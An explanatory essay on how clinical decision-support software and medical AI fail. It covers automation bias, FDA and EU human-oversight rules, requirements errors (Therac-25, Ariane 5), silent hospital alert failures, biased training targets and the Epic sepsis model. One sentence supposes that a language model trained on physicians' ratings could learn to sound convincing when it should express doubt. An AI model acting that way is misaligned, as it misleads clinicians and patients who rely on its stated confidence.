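Twenty hours of training did not protect the physicians in the Qazi trial. The trial had no untrained group, so training may still have reduced the damage. The study of the voice-based assistant mentions other work suggesting that physicians benefit more from language models when they also receive training. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot that started training earlier, giving second-year medical students a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits and an exercise using a chatbot.

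Dratsch also proposed making users feel accountable for their decisions. That might make them more careful, but it cannot give them information they lack, as when the operator at Tyler had no working dose display.

### When the model is more accurate than its reviewer

Some of these remedies could make care worse. A clinician who overrules a model more often will sometimes overrule a correct answer, and when the model is more accurate, there are more correct answers to overrule. The table shows 1,000 yes-or-no decisions checked by a reviewer who catches half of the model's errors but overrules 5 percent of its correct answers.

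| Model's accuracy alone | Errors caught | Correct answers wrongly overruled | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 40 | 86.0% |
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 90.5% |
| 95% | 25 | About 48 | About 92.8% |

This reviewer greatly improves a weak model, barely improves a good one, and makes a very good one worse. The break-even point is a model accuracy of about 91 percent. The trial with GPT-4 is consistent with the objection, since the model did well alone but did not significantly help the physicians. Models have improved a great deal since then. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* notes that advanced models now match or exceed trained physicians on nephrology board examinations, though much of that research uses multiple-choice questions.

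The table counts every error equally, but some errors do more harm than others. If the 25 errors caught at 95 percent accuracy would have killed patients, and the 48 wrongly overruled answers each led only to an extra blood test, the review was worth having. Clinicians also know things the model does not. They may see that a patient looks much sicker than the record suggests, or that the weight in the chart cannot be right. This advantage largely disappears in an experiment with written cases, because the clinician and the model work from the same text.

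The reply is strongest for selective review, in which clinicians overrule the model only when they can point to a fact it lacked. If the model is 95 percent accurate, and clinicians catch a quarter of its errors but wrongly overrule 1 percent of its correct answers, they would catch 12 or 13 errors per 1,000 cases and introduce 9 or 10, raising accuracy to 95.3 percent. To know whether its own reviewers help, a hospital would have to record how often they overrule the software and how often they are right when they do.

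### The US exemption for advice that clinicians can review

American law nevertheless gives the clinician's review a large role. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, so its makers do not need premarket notification, the process by which the FDA clears a device as equivalent to one already on sale. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), FDA guidance that does not bind companies or the agency, explains how the FDA interprets the exclusion.

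Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the FDA issued a revised version on January 6 without seeking public comment, which they call unusual for changes of this size. The FDA (2026) replaced it with another version on January 29. Software falls outside the definition of a device only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns or signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
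2. Its purpose is to display, analyze or print medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support health care professionals or give them recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The FDA adds that it must not replace or direct their judgment.
4. Its purpose includes letting those professionals independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it when they decide about a patient.

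Software that analyzes medical images fails the first criterion, so it remains a device no matter how well a radiologist can check its output. A drug-interaction warning can qualify for the exemption, but software that advises patients directly cannot.

The fourth criterion is close to Leveson and Turner's principle, because meeting it requires the developer to give the reviewer a means of checking. The FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose, the intended patients, the data it needs, and, in plain language, how the algorithm works and how well it performed in clinical studies. The output should also flag missing, corrupted or unexpected data for the individual patient. A similar warning on the Therac-25 would have alerted the operator at Tyler that the ion chambers had saturated.

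The agency defines automation bias as over-reliance on a suggestion from an automated system. It says the bias can lead clinicians to follow bad advice or to miss something because the software did not prompt them. It argues that the bias increases in urgent situations, when people have no time to consider other information. Software meant for a critical, time-sensitive decision therefore fails the fourth criterion and remains a device.

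In the FDA's examples, a program can avoid oversight if it estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, but not if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. Advice about back pain can avoid oversight if the pain is chronic, but not if it is acute and follows an injury. A sepsis alert meant to prompt immediate treatment would probably remain a regulated device too. Other cases are harder to classify. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency moved the time limit from the third criterion to the fourth but still did not explain when a decision counts as time-critical.

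It makes sense to keep oversight where clinicians have the least time to check, but the experiments give little reason to assume that they check well when they have time. The physicians in the Qazi trial had an average of 12½ minutes per case, other references at hand, and training in how to evaluate a language model, yet the errors still misled many of them. The fourth criterion depends on what the software is meant to let clinicians do, not on how often they catch its mistakes. The FDA says developers may need usability testing in some cases, but it does not set a minimum catch rate.

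The criterion also offers little protection when the software fails to recommend anything. If a program misses a dangerous drug interaction, there is no recommendation whose basis the physician can review.

A general language-model assistant is hard to fit into this scheme. A developer can describe the data and studies behind a tool for one disease, but an assistant that answers almost any medical question would need evidence for a huge range of uses. It can list references for each answer, but they help only if they support the answer and the physician reads them.

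### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union also relies on human review, but for AI systems that it regulates as high-risk, whereas the American exemption uses review as a reason to regulate less. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system in a safe state.

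Another provision requires the system to enable overseers "to remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output. Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, since physicians in the Qazi trial had trained in critical evaluation and still followed wrong advice. The requirement that overseers be able to detect anomalies is more useful because it comes closer to giving them a means of finding errors. Article 14 does not specify how many errors they should catch. The word "effectively" might eventually lead regulators to ask for evidence, but the text leaves that open. The article requires separate confirmation by two people only for certain biometric identification systems, not for medical advice.

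These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight. They will apply from December 2, 2027, to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, including those on medical devices. Under the original timetable, all of the Act's rules would have applied by August 2, 2027.

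The rules will generally apply to systems already in use before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A hospital could therefore keep using an image reader it bought in 2027, largely unchanged, without Article 14 ever applying to it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed, which could affect public hospitals.

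Medical AI might not remain subject to Article 14. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) reported that the compromise behind the July regulation kept AI medical devices in the high-risk category. But a separate European Commission document, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), would move the medical device laws to another part of Annex I. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains that AI medical devices would then remain within the Act's scope but no longer have to meet its high-risk requirements, including human oversight. The Commission could restore some of those requirements through later legislation. The July regulation has already moved machinery in the same way.

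## Working code with the wrong requirements

Coding mistakes caused both overdoses at Tyler and the second one at Yakima. The program did things nobody at AECL had intended. But software can also cause harm while doing exactly what its developers intended, because they asked for the wrong thing or because the conditions they had in mind no longer hold.

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) describes an example from the war in Afghanistan. A US soldier entered the coordinates for an air strike into a handheld GPS receiver, then noticed the battery was low and replaced it. When the receiver restarted, it reset the coordinates to its own position, as designed. The soldier pressed "Fire", and the strike reportedly killed three soldiers.

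The receiver lacked a *safety requirement*, a stated condition that a system must meet to prevent a hazard. The requirement could have been a minimum distance between the device and the target. The check would have been easy to program once someone had thought of it.

### Are coding errors the exception?

Leveson and Turner wrote that most computer-related accidents came from errors in the requirements, such as omissions and mishandled conditions in the software's environment. They described the Therac-25 accidents as "fairly unique" in involving coding errors. In 2017 Leveson attributed nearly all accidents involving software to flawed requirements. She criticized safety standards for concentrating on whether a program meets its requirements, since a program can fully meet requirements that are wrong.

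If Leveson is right, better programming and more testing against the specification would prevent only a small share of accidents. But neither article includes a count. She was drawing on decades of investigating accidents and reading accident reports. The National Research Council agreed that bugs cause only a "tiny proportion" of software failures, and that mistakes in working out the requirements cause the largest class. Yet it also complained that complete and reliable data on software failures were hard to find, so its agreement is another expert opinion rather than a measurement.

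The council also cited an FDA study of 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998. Faulty software accounted for 242 of them, and maintenance had introduced the defect in 192 of those cases. This fits the idea that changes are dangerous, but it does not settle Leveson's claim, because the defects introduced during maintenance may include ordinary coding mistakes.

### MacKenzie's count of deaths

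In *Knowing Machines*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie tried to count every accidental death worldwide up to the end of 1992 in which a computer was an important part of the cause. He first published the count in 1994. He went through each issue of *Software Engineering Notes*, a newsletter in which the computer scientist Peter Neumann collected reports of computer failures, and where he could, he found an official inquiry or independent investigation. He included accidents in which the computer worked as designed but people misunderstood it or trusted it too much.

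MacKenzie sorted the accidents by their main computer-related cause:

| Main cause | Deaths | Largest or best-known cases |
|---|---|---|
| Physical failure or interference | 48 | Radio interference with the missile defenses of a British warship, 1982 |
| Software error | 30 | Two Therac-25 patients; 28 US soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, 1991 |
| Human-computer interaction | 988, plus "tens" of cancer patients | Airliner crashes and shootdowns; radiotherapy underdoses in England |
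| Too little information | 9 | A patient's overdose of painkillers, possibly caused by an error in a medical expert system |

Software errors account for 30 of the 1,075 deaths with a definite figure, or about 3 percent. An airliner crash in Antarctica and the shooting down of two other airliners, one by Soviet and one by American forces, account for 816 of the deaths. Without those three disasters, the share due to software errors rises to 30 out of 259, or about 12 percent. Either way, coding errors caused a small minority of the deaths, as Leveson and Turner's claim would predict.

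The rest of their claim is harder to test because MacKenzie had no category for flawed requirements. His category "human-computer interaction" could mean that an operator was careless or that the designers failed to consider what operators would do. Some of the cases look like requirements flaws.

The English radiotherapy case is the closest to clinical decision support. At the North Staffordshire Royal Infirmary, staff had always corrected the dose by hand when the radiation source was closer to the patient's skin than usual. In 1982 the hospital introduced planning software that made the correction automatically, but nobody realized this, so staff kept correcting by hand. If the correction should lower the machine's setting by 20 percent, applying it twice delivers 20 percent too little radiation. About 1,000 patients received too low a dose before a new planning system exposed the error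 in 1991. MacKenzie could find no better estimate of the resulting deaths than "tens", because many patients would have died of cancer anyway.

The software and the staff both applied the same correction. Each calculated it correctly, but nobody had made sure that only one of them would apply it. A hospital that installs a dosing tool today could make the same mistake if the tool adjusts the dose for poor kidney function and the pharmacist then adjusts it again for the same reason.

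In 1992 an Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. The investigators' main hypothesis was that the pilots meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but instead set a rate of 3,300 feet per minute. The control panel showed both as two-digit numbers, distinguished only by a letter code and symbols on other displays. A later redesign used four digits for the descent rate. If the hypothesis is right, the display worked as specified, but the specification made two very different commands look almost alike.

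Even the error at Dhahran depended partly on how people used the system. A Patriot missile battery there failed to engage an incoming Iraqi missile because a programmer had left out one call to a routine that converted clock time. The corrected software arrived the day after the attack. The timing error grew for as long as the system ran, and after 100 hours it was about a third of a second, enough for the system to lose track of a target that fast. Army officials knew of the problem but assumed that nobody would run a battery for that long without restarting it, which took at most 90 seconds.

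These cases support Leveson, but choosing them involves judgment, and someone else could classify the A320 crash as pilot error. MacKenzie gave the total as 1,100 plus or minus 1,000. The newsletter relied mainly on the English-language press, and he found that it missed many fatal accidents with factory machinery. He also suspected that software errors were underreported because they leave no broken part in the wreckage. Such underreporting would make coding errors look rarer than they were. His count is therefore fairly good evidence that coding errors alone caused few of the known deaths, but it doesn't show how many of the others came from flawed requirements.

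### Ariane 5 and reused software

AECL reused routines from the Therac-20, whose hardware had made the routines' flaws harmless. Leveson and Turner warned that people often assume reused software is safer because it has been used so much. Past use is reassuring only if the new conditions are like the old ones.

The European rocket Ariane 5 exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight, on June 4, 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to navigation software that came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. The software stored a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed in 16 bits, which allowed a maximum of 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number became too large to store. The navigation computer treated this as a hardware failure and shut down, as its specification required. The backup computer ran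 the same software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier.

The calculation served no purpose after liftoff. It continued for about 40 seconds of flight because of an Ariane 4 requirement that had made interrupted countdowns easier to resume. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the navigation system's specification, so the supplier had no stated reason to test the software against that path. The board found that such a test on the ground would have exposed the problem.

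Decision-support software runs under new conditions whenever a hospital buys a tool that another hospital developed. Conditions can also change at a hospital that already uses the software.

### Hospital rules that failed unnoticed

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats, often disturbs the thyroid gland. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had a rule that reminded doctors to order a thyroid test for any patient who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes how the rule failed.

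Adam Wright chose this reminder as an example while demonstrating the hospital's record system in February 2013. It did not appear for several test patients who should have triggered it. The hospital had changed its internal code for amiodarone from 40 to 7099 in November 2009, but the rule still looked for 40. Staff fixed the rule the next day, more than three years after the code changed.

The failure was hard to see because it began gradually. Patients already taking amiodarone kept the old code in their records, so their reminders continued. New patients received the new code, but the rule would not have applied to them until they had taken the drug for a year. The number of reminders therefore did not fall in the first year. After that, it fell slowly as some patients stopped taking the drug and others started. The researchers estimated from the pattern before and after the failure that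 the rule should have fired 33,293 times. It fired 23,519 times, so about 29 percent of the reminders were missing. The number of patients affected was smaller than the number of missing reminders, because the same reminder could appear several times for one patient.

The researchers then graphed how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had fired. One that prompted doctors to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped in 2009 and started again in 2011. The official change log showed no edits, so the team restored old backup tapes and found that someone had added conditions for gender and smoking status to the rule without specifying which values should count. The software treated both conditions as false for every child, so the alert could never fire. Over 850 days, about 177,000 alerts failed to appear. The researchers suspected that an engineer had meant to edit a different rule.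 Someone later removed the conditions, again without recording the change.

Two other failures at the same hospital produced too many alerts. During a software upgrade, a programmer tidied up the reminder code, and the system began issuing about three times as many reminders as it should have. It suggested a mammogram and a Pap smear for a healthy two-month-old boy. In the other case, a server restart damaged an outside service that classified drugs, so the system advised doctors to start aspirin or a similar drug for heart patients who were already taking one. Users reported both problems almost immediately, whereas nobody is known to have reported the missing thyroid and lead reminders.

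Clinicians can question an absurd alert, but they have nothing to review when a reminder fails to appear. Doctors who relied on the thyroid reminder might even have been less likely to remember the test than doctors who had never had the reminder.

The changed drug code and the damaged drug classification fit Leveson's account, because the rules still worked as written but the data they relied on had changed. The other two failures do not fit, because a mistaken edit disabled the lead alert and a programming error caused the flood of reminders. Four cases from one hospital cannot establish how common each type is, but they suggest that coding mistakes deserve more attention in hospital software than Leveson's "nearly all" implies.

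Similar failures happen elsewhere. Of 29 chief medical information officers who answered the researchers' survey, 27 said their organizations had experienced at least one malfunction, and 18 reported problems after changes to codes or data fields. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and people who had seen such problems may have been more likely to reply. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) reports the same patterns across organizations and record systems, including problems when hospitals moved rules from one computing environment to another.

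Sometimes the person writing the rule overlooks a medically important distinction. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases involving how a drug enters the body. A common cause was a list that included routes by which the drug does not reach the rest of the body. For example, a rule that should consider only pills and injections might also count an eye drop or a skin cream. It could then warn about an interaction that will not happen, or fail to recommend a treatment because the patient is wrongly counted as already receiving it.

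### The heart-risk calculator

The QRISK2 formula estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. General practitioners in England use the result to help decide whom to offer treatments such as statins, which lower cholesterol. In April 2016 the software company TPP discovered a fault in the version built into SystmOne, its record system for general practices.

Medical records store diagnoses and other facts as codes, so the calculator needs a mapping from those codes to the items in its formula. TPP had made mistakes in this mapping. In a letter published by Pulse, a magazine for general practitioners, the NHS said that scores could be wrong when the calculator took data from the patient's record, but were unaffected if the doctor cleared the form and typed in the information. It said that scores dating back to 2009 might be inaccurate.

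TPP estimated that the fault affected about 260,000 to 270,000 patients, or roughly 100 in each of 2,600 practices, according to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected*. The fault had lasted up to seven years, probably because a wrong score doesn't look unusual. If a practice offers statins to patients with a risk of 10 percent or more, and a missing diagnosis lowers a patient's score from 12 percent to 8, neither the doctor nor the patient has an obvious reason to doubt the score. Doctors would have gotten the correct score by filling in the form by hand, but automatic entry is meant to save them that work.

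The regulator, the MHRA, said that the fault could have raised or lowered scores and that the overall risk to the affected patients was low. A low overall risk is plausible, since many errors would not have changed the treatment decision and doctors also considered other information. But the overall risk is a poor guide to the risk for patients whose scores crossed the treatment threshold.

The regulator learned of the problem on April 26 and wrote to practices on May 11, according to Management in Practice, a magazine for practice managers. TPP fixed the mapping in June, but the old scores remained in patients' records, so practices had to reassess the people affected. NHS England offered them £6.50 per patient toward the cost. Paying that for everyone in TPP's estimate would have cost about £1.7 million.

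### The training target as a specification

Someone can read the thyroid rule and check whether the number 40 still means amiodarone, but most learned models cannot be checked this way. Their developers supply past records and, for each one, the answer the model should have produced, called the *training target*. A training program then adjusts the model to match those answers as closely as possible. The target takes the place of a written specification, so choosing the wrong target has the same effect as writing the wrong requirement.

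Developers often can't use the quantity they care about because nobody has recorded it. No database records how much a patient needs extra care, for example, so the developer chooses a *proxy* from the data available, such as bills, diagnoses or deaths. The model learns to predict the proxy, even where it differs from what the developer wanted.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied software that US health systems used to choose patients for programs that gave extra help to people with complex needs. Its risk score was a prediction of how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more. But Black patients had lower costs than equally sick white patients, partly because they had less access to care. As a result, Black patients were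 considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

The model predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking its predictions against actual costs would not have revealed the bias. The researchers found it by comparing the scores with independent measures of health, such as the number of chronic conditions. They calculated that removing the bias would raise the proportion of Black patients among those automatically selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Working with the manufacturer, they found that having the model predict a combination of health and cost reduced the bias by 84 percent.

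More data would not have solved this problem, because even a perfect prediction of costs would have put equally sick patients in different places in the queue. Someone had to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict. A hospital can ask the same question about any learned model it buys, but only if the vendor discloses what the model was trained to predict.

Language-model assistants have a less definite target. Developers first train them to predict text, then adjust them using ratings of their answers, among other methods. If doctors rate answers by how convincing they sound, the model may learn to sound convincing when it should express doubt. Testing the model against patient outcomes would be a better check, but outcomes take much longer to collect than ratings.

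### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, the leading supplier of hospital record systems in the United States, offered a model that calculated a sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed the model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported an *area under the curve* of 0.76 to 0.83, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

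Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model independently in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They used records of 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them, or 7 percent. The model's area under the curve was 0.63.

The researchers also calculated what would happen if the hospital sent an alert at a score of 6, within the range that Epic recommended:

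| Result at a score of 6 or higher | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitalizations with an alert | 6,971 | 18% of all hospitalizations |
| Sepsis cases flagged | 843 | 33% of sepsis cases |
| Sepsis cases missed | 1,709 | 67% of sepsis cases |
| Alerted hospitalizations with sepsis | 843 of 6,971 | 12% positive predictive value |

Many of the patients the model flagged were already receiving treatment. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis (7 percent of all sepsis cases) whose doctors had not given them antibiotics promptly. An early warning could have helped these patients most, but clinicians would have had to respond to about 38 flagged hospitalizations to find each one (6,971 ÷ 183).

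Epic replied that the researchers had taken a hypothetical approach and had not done the tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model. Tuning the alert threshold could have reduced either false alarms or missed cases, but not both, because the area under the curve already accounts for every possible threshold. To improve on 0.63, a hospital would have to change the model itself or use it on different patients.

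Epic and Wong's team also defined sepsis differently. Epic's developers had relied on billing codes, which hospitals assign for payment, while Wong's team used clinical criteria from federal agencies. Some of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures may therefore reflect the choice of target rather than a poorly fitted model. But a model that predicts billing codes well would still not help the hospital much, since doctors want a warning about the disease itself.

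The result also depends on when the model makes its prediction. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Fahad Kamran and colleagues tested Epic's model on records of about 77,000 hospitalizations at Michigan. When they counted predictions from the entire stay, the area under the curve was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when they used only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they used only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a common test when sepsis is suspected. Much of the apparent accuracy seems to have come from signs that doctors were already worried. A model can score well by picking up a doctor's suspicion without giving that doctor much new information.

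A weak predictor can still be useful if it makes staff act faster. In *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration Using a Provider and Pharmacist Facing Sepsis Early Warning System* (2022), Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues report a randomized trial of the Epic model with 598 emergency patients in Cleveland. Patients whose doctors and pharmacists saw the warnings received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. They also spent more days alive and out of the hospital over the following month. Other hospitals might not get the same benefit, because an emergency department sees patients at an earlier stage than a ward does and the trial had a pharmacist ready to respond. But unlike the two Michigan studies, the trial measured what happened to patients.

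In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The new version used a more widely accepted definition of sepsis and relied less on whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. Epic also recommended that each hospital train the model on its own patients' data before using it. These changes addressed the problems with the target and the setting fairly directly. But local training also means that two hospitals with the same product may be running models that behave differently, so a good result at one is weaker evidence that the product will work at the other.

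A hospital can check its own version of the software by running it silently for a few months. The software calculates scores without showing them to clinicians, and reviewers later compare the scores with what happened to the patients. For sepsis, they should count only the scores from before doctors began to suspect it. Silent testing delays any benefit and doesn't show how clinicians will respond to the alerts, but it lets the hospital identify a model that performs badly before its alerts interrupt anyone.

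### What changes after installation

A model that passes this test can still become less accurate later if the patients change, as they did suddenly in 2020. Another study by Wong and colleagues, *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), found that daily alerts from the Epic model rose by 43 percent as COVID-19 arrived, even though the hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients. The rate per patient more than doubled. Some of those patients were seriously ill and may have deserved attention, but already overworked clinicians had far more alerts to handle, and the University of Michigan's hospital turned its alerts off.

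Changes in coding can affect a machine-learning model less visibly than they affected the thyroid reminder. Suppose a laboratory renames a blood test and the model no longer finds the result. If the software fills the gap with a normal value, the model will still produce scores, but they will be too low for the sickest patients. No alert stops entirely, and the hospital's total number of alerts may barely change.

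Medical practice changes too, sometimes because of the model. If a sepsis alert prompts early treatment and the patient never becomes seriously ill, the record may look like a false alarm. If the hospital retrains the model on such records, the model could stop raising alerts for the kinds of patients it had helped most. The hospital could reduce this problem by withholding alerts for a small random group of patients for comparison, but that is hard to justify once it believes the alerts save lives.

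Suppliers also update their products. The upgrade at Brigham and Women's Hospital was not supposed to affect reminders. An update to a language model can change its answers to thousands of questions in ways nobody listed in advance. A hospital could keep a fixed set of test questions with answers approved by its own specialists, run them on each update before adopting it, and review every answer that changed. The supplier would have to announce updates and let the hospital delay them.

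Counting alerts is an easy way to monitor simple rules. Wright's team estimated how many times each alert should have fired each day during its failure, using counts from before and after and allowing for weekends and long-term growth. They then compared these estimates with the actual counts. A hospital that made similar estimates from past counts alone would quickly notice an abrupt stop like the one in the lead alert. A slow decline is harder to detect this way, because a program that compares each week with the one before may never find a large difference.

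A test patient could have revealed the thyroid failure much sooner, but only if the hospital had entered a new amiodarone prescription for it through the ordinary ordering screen, with a start date more than a year in the past. That test would have failed on the first day after the drug code changed. A permanent test record created before November 2009 would have missed the failure, because it would have kept the old code and continued to trigger the reminder.

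Checking a learned model's accuracy takes longer because the hospital has to find out which patients really had the disease. Suppose the hospital in the earlier example, with 50 sepsis cases per 1,000 patients and a score that catches 80 percent of them, admits 1,000 patients a month. The score should catch about 40 cases a month, give or take 3 by chance. If its sensitivity fell to 60 percent, it would catch about 30, and one month of data would make the problem fairly clear. If it fell to 75 percent, it would catch only 2 or 3 fewer a month, and the hospital would need about a year of data to distinguish the drop from chance. For a small group of patients with 5 sepsis cases a month, the hospital could need many months of data to confirm even a large loss of accuracy.

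Many hospitals say they do some of this work. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), by Paige Nong and colleagues, analyzed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals. About 65 percent used predictive models. Of those, 61 percent had evaluated them for accuracy with data from their own health system, and 44 percent had evaluated them for bias. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), from the US health department's office for health information technology, reported higher figures from the 2024 survey. About four in five hospitals with predictive models said they evaluated or monitored them after installation.

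Hospitals reported their own conduct in both surveys, and a single accuracy check could count as evaluation, so the figures probably overstate how many would notice a gradual failure. Nong and colleagues also found that hospitals were more likely to evaluate models locally if they had developed their own models, had higher operating margins, or belonged to a larger health system. Poorer, independent hospitals are more likely to depend on a supplier's results from tests done elsewhere, even though their patients may differ most from those in the tests.

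## Failure probabilities, accuracy scores and evidence before use

A hospital that cannot test a product itself has to trust evidence from elsewhere, often from the supplier. The clinics that bought the Therac-25 were in that position. AECL gave several impressive figures for the machine's safety, but none properly accounted for the software faults that injured patients.

### The fault tree of 1983

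In March 1983, AECL analyzed the Therac-25 with a *fault tree*. The engineer starts with an accident, such as an overdose, and works backwards through everything that could cause it, multiplying the probabilities of independent failures that must happen together and adding the probabilities where any one failure is enough. Adding is accurate enough when the probabilities are small.

Leveson and Turner report that AECL's fault tree had a box labelled "Computer selects wrong energy" with a probability of 10^-11, or one in 100 billion. Another box, for the computer selecting the wrong mode, had a probability of 4 × 10^-9, or one in 250 million. AECL did not justify either number in its report.

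AECL stated its assumptions in the report. It assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and it left any remaining ones out of the analysis. It also assumed that only faulty components or random disturbances, such as electromagnetic noise, would cause computer errors. The two boxes referred to the computer but apparently covered only its hardware. At Tyler, a programming error left the beam with its X-ray settings after the operator had chosen electrons. This is close to the event in the second box, but the analysis had excluded programming errors.

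### Five orders of magnitude

After the Hamilton overdose in July 1985, AECL changed the switches that reported the turntable's position, so that a single wrong signal could no longer give the computer a false position. It told hospitals that the new design had improved the hazard rate by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. But in its final report to the FDA on the accident, AECL admitted that it could not be sure of the cause.

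Leveson and Turner could only guess how AECL arrived at the figure, but they suggested that someone had multiplied the probability of a switch failure by the probabilities that other protections would fail. Suppose a switch gives a false reading once in 100,000 uses. If the new design fails only when two switches are wrong at once, and the switches fail independently, the probability of failure drops to one in 10 billion, which is 100,000 times lower.

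However, the improvement applies only to accidents caused by the switches. If switches accounted for a tenth of the overdose risk and software for the rest, perfect switches would reduce the total risk by 10 percent. Leveson and Turner thought a software error had probably caused the Hamilton overdose, so the benefit may have been smaller.

The figure helps explain why staff at Yakima did not suspect an overdose in December 1985, three months after their machine received the new switches. The hospital's physicist later quoted AECL's claimed improvement, converted it to 10,000,000 percent, and wrote that because of it the staff had not believed the accelerator could malfunction.

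AECL made a similar claim in September 1986, when it told the FDA that the changes it planned after the Tyler accidents would improve safety "by many orders of magnitude" and virtually eliminate lethal doses like those at Tyler. Four months later, before clinics had received the changes, the second Yakima overdose exposed a different fault.

### What a clean record can prove

AECL also cited its testing. Its quality assurance manager told a meeting of users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours. When they questioned him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. In a deposition, he said AECL had done a small amount of software testing on a simulator and had otherwise tested the system as a whole.

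Hours of use are poor evidence about rare faults because most of those hours repeat the same ordinary steps. A tester who spent one hour editing prescriptions at different speeds would have had a better chance of finding the Tyler fault than an operator who spent a hundred hours entering them correctly.

Even a perfect record supports only a modest claim about risk. The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first accident. Suppose the machine had the same probability *p* of overdosing each patient, independently of the others. The chance of no accident among *n* patients would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest risk reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5 percent:

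(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 500 patients, the limit is 3/500, or 0.6 percent. From their record, Tyler's staff could have been 95 percent confident that the risk of a massive overdose was below about one in 167 patients, but they could not have ruled out a risk just below that, which no clinic would knowingly accept.

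The result is an upper limit, and the true risk may be far lower. The table shows the limits that the same rule gives for other records.

| Record without an accident | Highest risk compatible with it, at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 patients | 3% per patient |
| 500 patients | 0.6% per patient |
| 2,000 patients | 0.15% per patient |
| 2,700 hours of use | 0.11% per hour, or about one accident in 900 hours |

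Establishing a risk of 10^-11 per hour this way would take 300 billion accident-free hours, or about 34 million years on one machine. No test could have supported AECL's number, so the company must have calculated it from assumptions.

The rule assumes that the risk stays the same. At Tyler the risk rose as the operator learned to type faster, so the two years of safe treatments came partly from a period when the operator was slower and less likely to trigger the fault. A clinical AI tool's record can become outdated in the same way if the supplier changes the model or clinicians start checking its advice less carefully.

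### The dispute over risk estimates

In 2017 Leveson objected to estimating such probabilities for software at all. She argued that nobody can calculate the chance that a particular software flaw will cause a disaster, and that anyone who knew enough to do so could fix the flaw instead. Analysts therefore tend to leave out what they cannot quantify, such as mistakes in the software's requirements, even though these omissions may matter more than what they include.

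Leveson also wrote that in every software-related accident she had investigated or read reports about over 30 years, someone had used a probabilistic risk assessment to convince decision makers that the accident could not happen. Some engineers and managers still believed the assessment after an accident had proved it wrong.

This is strong evidence that a low estimated probability of failure does not prevent accidents, but weaker evidence that risk assessments usually mislead people. Someone who studies accidents sees only the assessments that failed to prevent one. If engineers strengthen a weak part because of an assessment, there may be no accident to investigate.

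As an alternative, Leveson pointed to SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program. It bases decisions on facts that someone can verify through observation, measurement or testing, and does not allow predicted probabilities. Before the program began in 1963, the Navy lost a submarine about every three years. Over the next 54 years, it lost none of the submarines in the program.

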